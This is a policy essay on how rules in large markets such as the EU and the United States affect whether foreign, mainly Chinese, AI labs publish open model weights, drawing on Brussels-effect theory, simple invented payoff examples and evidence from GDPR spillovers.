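# How the rules of large markets affect foreign labs' decisions to publish AI model weights

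## What can a lab do when a large foreign market restricts its models?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to an input. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from outside the United States, especially from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). People on every continent use these models, and several governments have restricted them or discussed doing so. A company that trains such models, or "lab", then has to decide what to do with its next model's weights, and its decision affects people in countries that had no part in making the rule. A change that one jurisdiction's rule causes in what firms do elsewhere is called a spillover.

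### Weights, hosts and licences

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares a model's weights to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm turns during training until the model predicts text well. American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Customers use these models through an app, or from their own programs through an application programming interface (API), but never get a copy. An open-weight release gives people a copy of the model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, keep their data in-house, and train it further for their own purposes.

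Running a large open model takes a lot of hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). No office computer can run a model that large, so most people who want to use one need a host, meaning a company other than the developer that runs the model for customers or stores its files. Amazon runs open models for customers of its Bedrock service. Hugging Face, in New York, stores model files for download. OpenRouter, also American, is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to competing hosts.

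A licence sets out what a downloader may do with the weights. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow almost anything, including resale. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) showed Chinese labs moving towards such terms. Alibaba and DeepSeek had limited commercial use of some 2024 models, but in 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Some labs have since put conditions back on their largest models. These conditions are only legal restrictions, and the weights still run for someone who breaks them.

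Officials and journalists often call these models "open source", which overstates what the labs give away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data that is asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. So a law requiring a description of training data would require a lab to provide information it has not released, even if its weights are already on thousands of computers.

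A lab cannot take back weights it has published. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, noted that Hugging Face could delete a file but that people who already have it can share it by other means. Mistral, a French lab, released one model over BitTorrent, a network in which users copy files directly from one another. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant only for approved applicants. Meta tried to get the copies taken down while they spread. Four months later it published the weights of Llama 2 itself, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. Downloaders can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, as CFG's *Beyond the binary* warns, and the developer cannot stop them.

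A lab can switch off its hosted service in a country within a day, but it cannot disable weights it has already published. A new restriction therefore affects the lab's next release and the companies that host or use its earlier models.

### How a lab earns money from a model it gives away

A lab earns income most directly from its own hosted service. Alibaba publishes Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0, so anyone can download the weights and run them on their own without paying Alibaba. Its cloud division charges for fine-tuning the model and for running it on reserved machines. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses this as its main reference case.

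When a lab publishes a model's weights, other hosts can sell the same model for less. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash on August 26, 2026, and a day later twelve rivals were offering it on OpenRouter. By September 15 there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai, whose share of the model's traffic there had fallen from 88% to 22%. These figures come from the research group Epoch AI, as summarized by a Chinese journalist, 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. According to the same summary, DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models, though *Дар всему человечеству* (InoSMI, 2026), a Russian translation of a South China Morning Post article, limits that figure to spending through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers can easily compare prices, so these numbers probably exaggerate how fast a lab loses its ordinary customers. A strong release can also bring customers in.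 Moonshot's overseas revenue rose almost fourfold after it launched one of its earlier models, according to an internal letter reported by SiliconANGLE (2026).

Labs have begun to ask companies that host their models for a share of the revenue. Goldman Sachs calls this "paid weights", according to Dina (2026), *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese survey of the new licences, describes their terms. A company that sells access to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and earns more than $50 million a year in total must sign a separate agreement, while the smaller Qwen3.8-27B stays under Apache 2.0. MiniMax set a $20 million threshold for its M3 model, counting only revenue from the product that uses it. Moonshot put a similar condition for large hosts in the licence of its July 2026 flagship, Kimi K3. Amazon has since added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to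 Bedrock under what Chinese media describe as a revenue-sharing deal.

It is unclear how much income the clauses will bring in. Huxiu concluded in August that they had so far created an opening for negotiation but no significant income for anyone. They also apply to few companies. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, far below any of the thresholds. Outside China, the obvious payers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so much of the new income depends on what the US government lets them do.

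Alibaba can also profit when other people use its models, because many of them rent its computers to run them. 张 reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its chief executive credits the open-model ecosystem with driving demand. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own. Z.ai made 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on the machines of customers including government bodies, state enterprises and banks, but that share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026 as it moved towards selling through its API.

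Publishing weights can also improve a lab's reputation, and a foreign ban does little direct damage to that benefit, because a recruit in Beijing can still admire a model that American banks may not use. Meinhardt and colleagues describe open release as a way for a lab's researchers to gain credibility in the global AI community. Interviewees in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) valued it for showing their skills to potential employers, so a lab that publishes has something to offer recruits. Investors presumably notice too. In June 2026 Moonshot was seeking a valuation of $30 billion in its third financing in six months, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026), though it is unclear how much of that valuation depends on open weights.

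### Five responses

When a foreign market restricts its models, a lab has five broad courses open to it:

- Publish worldwide on unchanged terms. The lab posts the same files under the same licence and leaves hosts and users in the restricting market to cope with the rule.
- Comply everywhere. The lab changes the model, its safety testing or its documentation to satisfy the strict market, and everyone in the world gets that one version.
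- Make a regional version. The lab offers a separate product or set of terms in the strict market and keeps the ordinary one for everybody else.
- Publish with a licence exclusion. The weights go online, but the licence grants no right to use them in named countries.
- Withhold the weights or leave the market. The lab sells only a hosted service, or stops serving the country.

Some of these options work differently for weights than for ordinary goods. A carmaker can sell different models in Europe and Asia with little fear that Europeans will import the wrong one. But if a lab posts a regional version of its weights beside the ordinary version, anyone with a browser can download either, so regional versions suit hosted services much better than downloadable weights.

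Excluding a market from a model's licence has a related weakness, because it stops only people who respect licences. MiniMax excluded the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the licence of its video model H3. Large companies with legal departments mostly respect such terms, but even for them the exclusion's legal basis is uncertain, since US copyright law generally requires a human author and, as 张 points out, an automated process produces the weights.

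Withholding the weights has a wider effect outside the restricting market than any other response except full compliance. It is arguably worse for outsiders than full compliance, because developers in countries with no restriction lose the model too. Leaving the market while still publishing the weights has a much smaller effect. The lab's own service there ends, but a local host can take over the customers.

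Labs can combine these responses, and can treat a flagship model differently from a small one, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret from outside. A lab that publishes on unchanged terms may have considered the foreign rule and dismissed it, or may never have thought about it. A model that a lab decided not to publish often leaves no public trace.

### Which market is large in which respect

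The United States leads in AI spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion as of September 2026, according to Epoch AI figures that 张 reports. Six leading Chinese developers (ByteDance, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax) together had about a tenth of that. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional advisory commission on China, cites Bloomberg estimates of 2025 AI capital spending: at least $350 billion by four American companies and less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers. A Bank of America estimate for China is much higher, at $98 billion. All these figures group companies by where they are headquartered, and American companies sell worldwide, so they are only a rough guide to what customers in the United States spend.

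Chinese open models have so far won a small part of that spending. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports data from Ramp, a payments company that tracks AI purchases among its business customers. Of those that bought any AI in July 2026, 6.1% paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Most Chinese labs value the American market mainly for the income they hope to earn there in the future. The United States matters to them more immediately as a source of chips and as the home of Hugging Face, OpenRouter and the big clouds, through which Chinese weights reach users in third countries.

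The European Union has about 450 million consumers and, unlike the United States, a general law on AI models. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It exempts models under free and open-source licences from some of these duties, unless they are "systemic-risk" models, which are very capable and carry extra duties. The Act as adopted presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Luong estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model whose weights Alibaba kept private, took 1.5 × 10^25, just over that threshold. Few of the companies the Act concerns are European. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists only Mistral from outside the United States and China among the largest labs.

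China is the home market of most leading open-weight labs. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to July 2026, Xinhua reported. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter that August had open weights, and that Chinese labs had built seven of the eight. At home, ByteDance's Doubao app had about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million, according to QuestMobile data cited by 张. These users bring in little revenue, which is one reason the labs look abroad. The Chinese government also has a different kind of power over these labs than the US government or the EU. A lab can leave a foreign market, but its staff, offices and bank accounts stay in China, and Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives.

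### Whom the rule binds

Two rules with the same purpose can affect publication quite differently, depending on whether they bind the developer, the host, the user or the chip supplier.

A rule that binds the developer, as the AI Act does, directly affects the decision to publish. It constrains only a lab with something to lose in the jurisdiction, such as paying customers or a local office. Some measures that appear to regulate developers actually bind their suppliers. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive US goods and technology without a licence. The legal duty falls on anyone exporting to Z.ai. Z.ai published GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence that July, and Amazon now hosts one of that model's successors.

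A rule on hosts would, for example, forbid Amazon to run a model or Hugging Face to store it. The lab could still publish, but it would lose fees and much of its reach. Such a rule is a real possibility in the US. The Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, although Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Labs could also store their files elsewhere. Chinese platforms such as AtomGit have attracted more than 11 million registered users, according to Xinhua.

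Rules on users, such as a ban on a model in government offices, reduce demand for the model but leave its weights available. They are also the hardest rules to enforce. An open model can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, and although a ministry can audit its own machines, nobody audits those of hobbyists. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source of data shows where people are using open models.

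Rules on chip suppliers affect a lab earliest, before its model exists. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have tightened exports of advanced chipmaking technology, and BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) describes computing power in China as scarce as a result. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia, the American chip designer. Scarcity makes training harder and leaves labs with too few machines to serve their customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Scientific American that this makes open weights more attractive, because publication lets a lab use "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". If Chan is right, chip controls give Chinese labs a reason to publish, and a ban on American companies hosting their models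 would remove part of that reason.

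## When should a market's rules change what firms do elsewhere?

A lab that faces a foreign restriction has much the same decision to make as a carmaker or a chemical company. Scholars have studied those industries for decades and have a theory of when a strict rule in one market changes what companies sell in others. The theory fits hosted AI services fairly well, but several of its assumptions fail for published model weights.

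### The California and Brussels effects

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the American political scientist David Vogel argued that economic integration can, under certain circumstances, strengthen consumer and environmental standards, as he and Kagan recount in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. He called this the California effect, in contrast to the "race to the bottom" that critics of globalisation have long warned of, in which countries loosen their rules to attract business. California has a large market and tends to regulate strictly. A carmaker that wants customers there has to build a car that meets the state's limits, and may then find it cheaper to sell that car across the country than to run a second production line.

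Anu Bradford, a law professor, applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which gave the wider phenomenon its name. Foreign companies would often prefer a laxer rule, but they comply with the EU's because they would otherwise lose their European customers, so the EU does not need a treaty or a threat. *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford's shorter version of the article, lists five conditions for this to happen. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, a preference for strict ones, and regulatory targets that cannot move away. Companies must also find it impossible or too expensive to split their product by region.

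A strict market's influence on a company depends on how much the company sells there compared with what it could sell at home or in third countries. Japanese and Korean carmakers, who sell a lot of cars in Europe, adapted to the EU's rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. American carmakers, who sold almost none there, barely responded.

A big market has little influence on what companies do elsewhere unless its regulator knows its subject and can shut out companies that disobey. Bradford used this condition to explain why the fast-growing Asian economies did not yet set world standards. The regulator must also want strict rules, because a company that meets the toughest standard has usually met the laxer ones too. The United States had the toughest consumer and environmental standards until the 1980s, and European companies adjusted to them. Since then the EU's have been the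 toughest.

The condition about targets is that whatever is being regulated cannot easily move out of the rules' reach. European shoppers stay in Europe however strict the food-safety rules become, so a company must either satisfy the rules or give up those shoppers. Capital moves more easily, so if the EU put a heavy tax on financial transactions, traders could take their business to another financial centre.

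These four conditions only get a company to comply inside the strict market. For the rule to spread, the company must also have a reason not to keep two versions of its product or business. Bradford calls this condition non-divisibility. The reason can be economic. Dow Chemical announced that everything it made would meet REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it was sold. The reason can also be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, American authorities had already cleared the deal, but two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Finally, the reason can be technical. American farmers could in principle grow one set of genetically modified crops for Europe and another for home, but pollen drifts between fields and the two harvests would need separate trucks and silos. Some farmers therefore grow only the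 varieties that the EU has approved.

When companies can cheaply split a product by market, one market's rules don't change what they do elsewhere. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and an employer can follow European labour law in Europe and looser law elsewhere. Bradford also expected companies' ability to split products to change over time. Google once found it technically difficult to isolate its European data collection, and a company in that position has a strong reason to find a way to do it.

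### Companies that copy and governments that copy

The "Brussels effect" can be de facto, where companies apply the strict rule worldwide although no other government requires it, or de jure, where other governments write the rule into their own law. The first can lead to the second, since an exporter that already bears the cost of a strict rule has a motive to lobby its home government to impose it on local competitors. Evidence for this route is scarce, at least for EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, could point to only one EU regulation, an environmental auditing scheme, that had spread this way. They describe three other routes to de jure adoption. Governments may copy a rule that looks well made, accept it through international bodies such as standard-setting organisations, or adopt it because the EU attaches trade benefits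 to it.

Showing that one government copied another is difficult, because two governments with the same problem may arrive at the same rule independently. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with developing countries tightening their emission standards when they export cars and car parts to countries with stricter ones. Yet Bradford uses car emissions as an example of rules that do not spread from company to company, because manufacturers fit different technology for different markets. So a rule may spread among governments even if companies do not spread it themselves.

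Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the think tank CEPA, names Peru as the main exception, with two AI laws modelled on the European approach, and finds similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Almada's *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* gives two reasons why other countries may be less likely to copy the Act than the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The Act relies on institutions that only the EU has, and its text reflects bargains among European politicians that other countries have no reason to repeat. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act is better understood as one approach among several, in a world where regulators learn from each other.

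Whether other governments copy the AI Act doesn't settle what labs will do, because a lab can follow the Act worldwide even if no other parliament passes a similar law. Copying matters to labs mainly because it enlarges the territory where a rule applies, so a lab would have to give up more of the world market to avoid it.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They split a company's decision in two. It has to decide whether the strict market is still worth serving. If it is, the company has to choose between selling the compliant product everywhere and keeping another version for the rest of the world. Slightly simplified, their condition for selling one version everywhere is:

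> sales abroad of the compliant version − cost of complying abroad > sales abroad of the ordinary version − cost of meeting other countries' rules − cost of running two versions

The cost of designing the compliant version appears on neither side, because the company has already paid it to stay in the strict market.

Running two versions of a product costs more the earlier in development they have to separate. Tesla cut back its Autopilot driving assistant in Europe with a software update, without changing its cars elsewhere. A chatbot company can use IP addresses to show only European users a notice that they are talking to a machine. A rule about training data is much harder to confine to one market. If a model's training data break the rule, the developer may have to train another model, and would rather sell that model everywhere than maintain two.

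They expected companies to apply parts of the Act worldwide. Medical devices were their clearest case, because manufacturers already build one product to satisfy both European and American regulators, and repeating the safety studies would be very expensive. They thought companies were also likely to do this for some foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build products on. That depended partly on whether the final Act covered such models, which it does, and on whether compliance would mean changing how developers train them. Engler (2022), in the Brookings paper *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*, was more sceptical overall, but thought international platforms such as LinkedIn were likely to run one compliant algorithm everywhere.

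Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect bans to spread, since a company can simply stop selling the banned product in Europe. They allowed for two exceptions. The company might alter the product until it falls outside the ban and sell that version everywhere, or the ban might damage the product's reputation in other countries. Several American measures depend on who made a model, so a Chinese lab cannot comply by changing the weights and has no compliant version to release elsewhere. Such a ban could still have an effect through reputation if, for example, a bank in Brazil avoided a model because American banks are not allowed to use it.

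The paper argued that a "Washington effect" was unlikely because the United States would probably not regulate AI more strictly than the EU. It also argued that EU rules would probably not have much effect in China, since China's big technology companies mostly did not operate abroad. That assumption no longer holds, as the worldwide use of Chinese open models shows.

There is little evidence yet on whether companies have applied the AI Act outside Europe. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked AI companies' privacy policies and found that the GDPR's vocabulary was common, but only Mistral mentioned the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. However, privacy policies are unlikely to show whether a company complies with rules on testing and technical documentation, and the EU did not publish its final guide to those rules until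 July 2025.

### A hosted service in numbers

An invented example shows how these costs interact. Suppose a lab sells only a hosted service, which brings in 30 in a market that is about to regulate it and 50 elsewhere. The new rule allows the service if the lab makes certain changes. Making them everywhere costs 20, including lost sales to foreign customers who preferred the old version. Making them only in the regulated market costs 12, plus 5 for running two versions. The table shows what the lab has left under each response, first with these figures and then with two variations.

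| Response | Original figures | Running two versions costs 10 | Compliance costs 35 everywhere, or 32 in all for a regional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | 60 | **60** | 45 |
| Regional version | **63** | 58 | 48 |
| Withdraw from the market | 50 | 50 | **50** |

With the original figures, the lab makes a regional version and customers elsewhere see no change. Making the changes worldwide costs 8 more than making them in one market, so the lab complies everywhere only if running two versions costs more than 8. This worldwide compliance, called the Brussels effect, appears only in the middle column. The regulated market is worth 30 to the lab, so the lab leaves if the cheapest way of complying costs more than 30.

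The extra 8 would normally grow with the lab's foreign sales, because more customers would be using a version they like less. This is one reason Siegmann and Anderljung expected a larger market outside the EU to weaken the effect. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more.

### The conditions applied to downloadable weights

A large market gives a government leverage over companies that earn money there. If most of a lab's American users run its weights on their own machines without paying, the United States has little of this leverage over the lab, much as Europe has little over American carmakers that sell no cars there. Bradford's theory leaves out the leverage the United States has because Hugging Face and the big cloud companies are based there.

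Competition also weakens the effect of market size. Siegmann and Anderljung expected rules to spread most easily in industries with a few multinational companies, which can all adopt the same policy without losing customers to each other. Open-weight labs have many competitors. If changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator make one lab's model worse, developers can quickly download another lab's model.

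On paper, European regulators can reach almost any published model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that posting a model on Hugging Face is enough for the AI Act to apply. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the 2021 proposal for the Act had less reach abroad than the GDPR, but *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the adopted Act's reach as similar to the GDPR's.

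Enforcing the Act against a foreign lab is difficult. Regulators cannot watch what people do with weights they have downloaded. As CFG explains, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the Act therefore concentrates on what developers can do before release, such as building in safeguards and warning the businesses that will use the model. If a foreign lab skips these steps, the EU can fine it, but a fine has little force against a company with no European revenue. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that EU product law lets national authorities order intermediaries to stop offering a product, which may be more useful here. They were less sure that the authorities would have enough staff. The European Commission had estimated between 1 and 25 extra staff per member state.

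Strict rules spread most easily when a company can satisfy them once for everybody. Some AI Act duties work this way for published weights. A lab that has tested and documented a model before release can post the same documents for the whole world with almost no extra work, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected documentation to spread for that reason. Duties that continue after release, such as monitoring how people use a system, are a poor fit for weights because the developer usually has no contact with the people running them. Where China's own rules are stricter, a European rule requires nothing new of Chinese labs. By 2022, for example, China already regulated recommendation algorithms more strictly than the EU was likely to.

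An AI rule is no more likely than a food-safety rule to make consumers leave Europe, but the computer that runs the model can be anywhere. A company in Europe can download the weights, run them on a server in another country and use the results at home. EU lawmakers anticipated this, and the Act's introductory text extends its scope to providers abroad when they intend a system's output for use in the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) identifies a possible way around it. If a person outside the EU reads the model's output, makes a decision and sends only that decision to Europe, it is debatable whether what arrives is an AI system's output.

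Model weights differ most from other products in how hard they are to split by region. Since anyone can download any version that a lab posts, the lab makes one decision for the whole world, much as General Electric and Honeywell had to with their proposed merger. Bradford's theory seems to predict that the strictest rule then governs every copy.

But that prediction depends on what happens when a company gives up the strict market. A chemical company that gives up Europe loses its customers there, but a lab can close its European service, post its weights anyway and still have European users, though it earns less from them. Because nobody can split weights by region, a lab with a lot of European revenue has to comply everywhere or keep its weights private. A lab with hardly any European revenue can publish and ignore the rule, and this is probably the more common position among Chinese open-weight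 labs today.

### The same lab decides whether to publish

Leaving compliance costs aside, suppose the lab in the invented example can also publish its model's weights. Publishing cuts its hosted sales by 10 in each market, because other hosts offer the same model for less. It also brings in 6 in the rest of the world and 8 in the restricting market, from hosts that pay for the right to sell the model and from customers who would not otherwise have heard of the lab. The restricting market's government can leave the lab alone, bar its hosted service, or bar its hosted service and also bar local companies from hosting its model.

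| Decision | Both markets open | Lab's service banned | Local hosts banned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights private | **80** | 50 | **50** |
| Publish the weights | 74 | **54** | 46 |

Publishing always leaves the lab 4 worse off in the rest of the world. In the restricting market, it leaves the lab 2 worse off as long as the lab can sell its own service there, so the lab keeps the weights private. Once the government bans that service, the lab has no sales there to lose, and publishing brings in 8 through local hosts, which more than covers the loss elsewhere. The lab then publishes the weights, and developers in third countries gain access to them. If the government also bans local hosting, the 8 disappears, the lab keeps the weights private, and those developers lose access because of a rule made in another country.

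The prospect of a ban on hosting can discourage a lab from publishing its weights even before the ban is passed. Suppose the government has banned the lab's service and may also ban local hosts. Publishing is then worth 54 minus 8 times the probability of the second ban, and keeping the weights private is worth 50, so the lab should publish only if it thinks that probability is below one half. Since it cannot take the weights back, a lab that is unsure may prefer to wait.

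These results would change if publishing brought in 13 in the rest of the world instead of 6. The lab would then publish in all three situations, earning 81 rather than 80, 61 rather than 50, and 53 rather than 50, so nothing the restricting government did would affect the release. The most important number in the example is therefore what publishing earns a lab outside the restricting market. For real labs, it is also one of the hardest to find out.

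The example also leaves out competition. If a competitor publishes a model of similar quality, the lab loses some of its hosted sales whether or not it publishes, so publishing costs it less. With several labs releasing strong models every few months, rivals' releases may affect the lab's decision more than any foreign rule does.

The example also leaves out the lab's own government, which could forbid the lab to publish or press it to publish for national prestige. The lab could hardly refuse because complying would leave it 4 worse off. The example also counts only revenue, but a founder who believes in open research, or who needs published work to attract good engineers, might publish in the first column and accept 74 instead of 80.

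## What did foreign firms do when privacy and platform laws reached them?

Software companies had to respond to foreign regulators long before any government restricted an AI model. The European Union has applied a strict privacy law to companies abroad since 2018 and a law on the largest digital platforms since 2023. In 2024 the United States passed a law to force the sale of TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. Companies have responded to these laws in nearly all the ways open to an AI lab, and researchers have measured how common some of the responses to the privacy law were.

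### How the GDPR reaches companies abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) explains how its reach over websites depends on where the company and the visitor are. The GDPR covers every site based in the EU, even when the visitor is elsewhere. It also covers sites based abroad that deliberately offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. To decide whether a foreign site is targeting people in the EU, regulators look at such things as its language, currency and marketing. The GDPR does not cover dealings between sites and visitors that are both outside the EU.

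The GDPR also raised the maximum fine. Under the older national laws, it ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country. It is now €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A site that hands visitors' data to an outside supplier shares responsibility for what the supplier does.

A fine is harder to collect from a company with no European office. An unnamed person at an American newspaper publisher said the company tried to follow the GDPR but did not believe it had to, since it had no European subsidiary to penalise (Poynter, 2021). Many open-weight labs could reason the same way.

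### Websites with no European visitors

Most web pages load material from other companies' servers, such as an advertisement or a script that counts visitors. Each request can reveal something about the visitor, and some suppliers store a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the device later. Peukert and colleagues used a public archive that loads websites' home pages about every two weeks. For 110,706 sites, they counted the outside domains that each page contacted from May 2017 to November 2018, and estimated how far the count dropped when the GDPR took effect, allowing for the trend in each group.

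| Site's location | Visitors | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row shows the spillover to about 68,600 sites that had no legal duty to change anything. On average, these sites cut their outside suppliers a little under a third as much as European sites with European visitors did.

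The reduction didn't last. By mid-November these sites were contacting far more outside domains than they had just before the law. Their use of cookies returned to its old level by October, then fell again in all four groups at about the time new versions of Safari and Firefox began to block many tracking cookies. The browser changes may therefore have done more for these visitors' privacy than the EU law did.

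The 2.2% is also less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests. The GDPR affected the whole web, so the estimate rests on timing. Peukert and colleagues checked one rival explanation, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data that broke in March 2018, and found that requests to Facebook's servers fell much more in May than in March. They counted a site as having a European audience if it used a European country's domain or an official EU language other than English, or if it appeared in a traffic ranking for an EU country. An English-language site with a few thousand European readers could therefore be counted in the last row, although its owner had some reason to worry about the law.

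Worry about breaking the GDPR probably explains much of the drop in trackers. Most of the cuts came from less popular sites, while those among the world's 1,000 most visited changed much less. A large company can pay lawyers to find out exactly what the law requires of it, but the owner of a small site who can't tell whether the GDPR applies may delete a few trackers and put them back when no fine arrives.

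### Rights for everybody or only for Europeans

Four days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft (2018) promised the law's central rights to all its consumer customers worldwide, letting them find out what data the company held about them, correct it, delete it or take it elsewhere. More than 1,600 Microsoft engineers had worked on GDPR projects, and the company already had a privacy dashboard through which customers could use these rights, so opening it to Americans presumably cost little. Microsoft also used the announcement to promote its cloud, telling other businesses that keeping their data there was the easiest way to comply.

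Facebook offered the same settings and controls worldwide but did not promise European-style rights to everyone, according to the Associated Press article *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018).

Two studies by legal scholars examined which approach was more typical, and their results seem to conflict. For *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services rewrote their policies because of the GDPR, but most of those limited at least some of the new rights to people in the EU, and only a small minority gave everyone GDPR-level protection. Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler of New York University found that 75% of the 177 companies they studied used identical policy language for Americans and Europeans, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*.

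The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. A company with one mediocre policy for everybody would count as uniform for Davis and Marotta-Wurgler but as non-compliant for Frankenreiter, and Davis said that even the European policies often fell short of the GDPR. The samples also differ. The disagreement matters less than it seems because both studies cast doubt on the usual explanation for spillovers, that running two versions costs too much. Frankenreiter found little sign that this cost drove the companies that did extend European rights, and thinks publicity and a privacy-friendly brand may explain more.

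Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that companies extended the cheaper protections more often than the expensive ones, but the best predictor was whether a company had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff tell their American colleagues the GDPR is a big deal, and that the colleagues listen. A lab's European office might therefore influence its policies elsewhere in ways that a comparison of revenue and compliance costs would miss.

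### Newspapers that shut Europeans out

American newspapers had two years to prepare for the GDPR, but about a third of the 100 largest blocked European visitors instead (South 2018, *More than 1,000 U.S. news sites are still unavailable in Europe*). They included the Los Angeles Times, the Chicago Tribune and the New York Daily News (Reints 2018, *These Major U.S. News Sites Are Blocked in the EU*). Lee Enterprises, which owns many local papers, said its European traffic was "de minimis", too small to matter, and that it had no plans to comply. A local paper sells advertising to local businesses, so it loses almost nothing by blocking European readers.

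The blocks hurt Europeans and Americans travelling in Europe, but readers at home noticed no difference. So these publishers produced no spillover, as the theory predicts for a company that earns very little in the strict market.

Many of them later changed course. Poynter found that by October 2021 nine of the ten largest American papers complied with the GDPR and only Newsday still blocked European readers. A Gannett executive explained that California and other places had since passed their own privacy laws, and that a company complying with the GDPR could meet most of them with small adjustments. A block is easy to put up and take down, so a publisher can leave a market, watch what other governments do and come back.

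### Apps that disappeared everywhere

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019, finding them by following the store's suggestions of similar apps until almost no new ones appeared. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until autumn 2017, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. By the end of 2018, the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2% after the law took effect.

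Most of the departed apps were obscure, and together they accounted for about 3% of total usage. The missing new apps were a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed and so gave up many good ones. Janßen and colleagues used a model of consumer demand to estimate that the benefit people got from apps would eventually fall by 32%.

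If the GDPR caused apps to disappear, its effect was worldwide. Apps that disappeared from the German version of the store also disappeared from versions for countries outside the EU. Within a year, 42.1% of apps by European developers were gone. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including Japan, India and Israel, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%.

That pattern is reason to doubt that the GDPR was the cause. Google lets developers choose the countries where an app is available, so a Japanese developer who feared the GDPR could have dropped Europe and kept Japan, as the newspapers did. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests another cause, Google's own removal of apps from its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android. It also began removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.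 The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple carried out no such removals, and its store lost only a few percent of its apps over those months.

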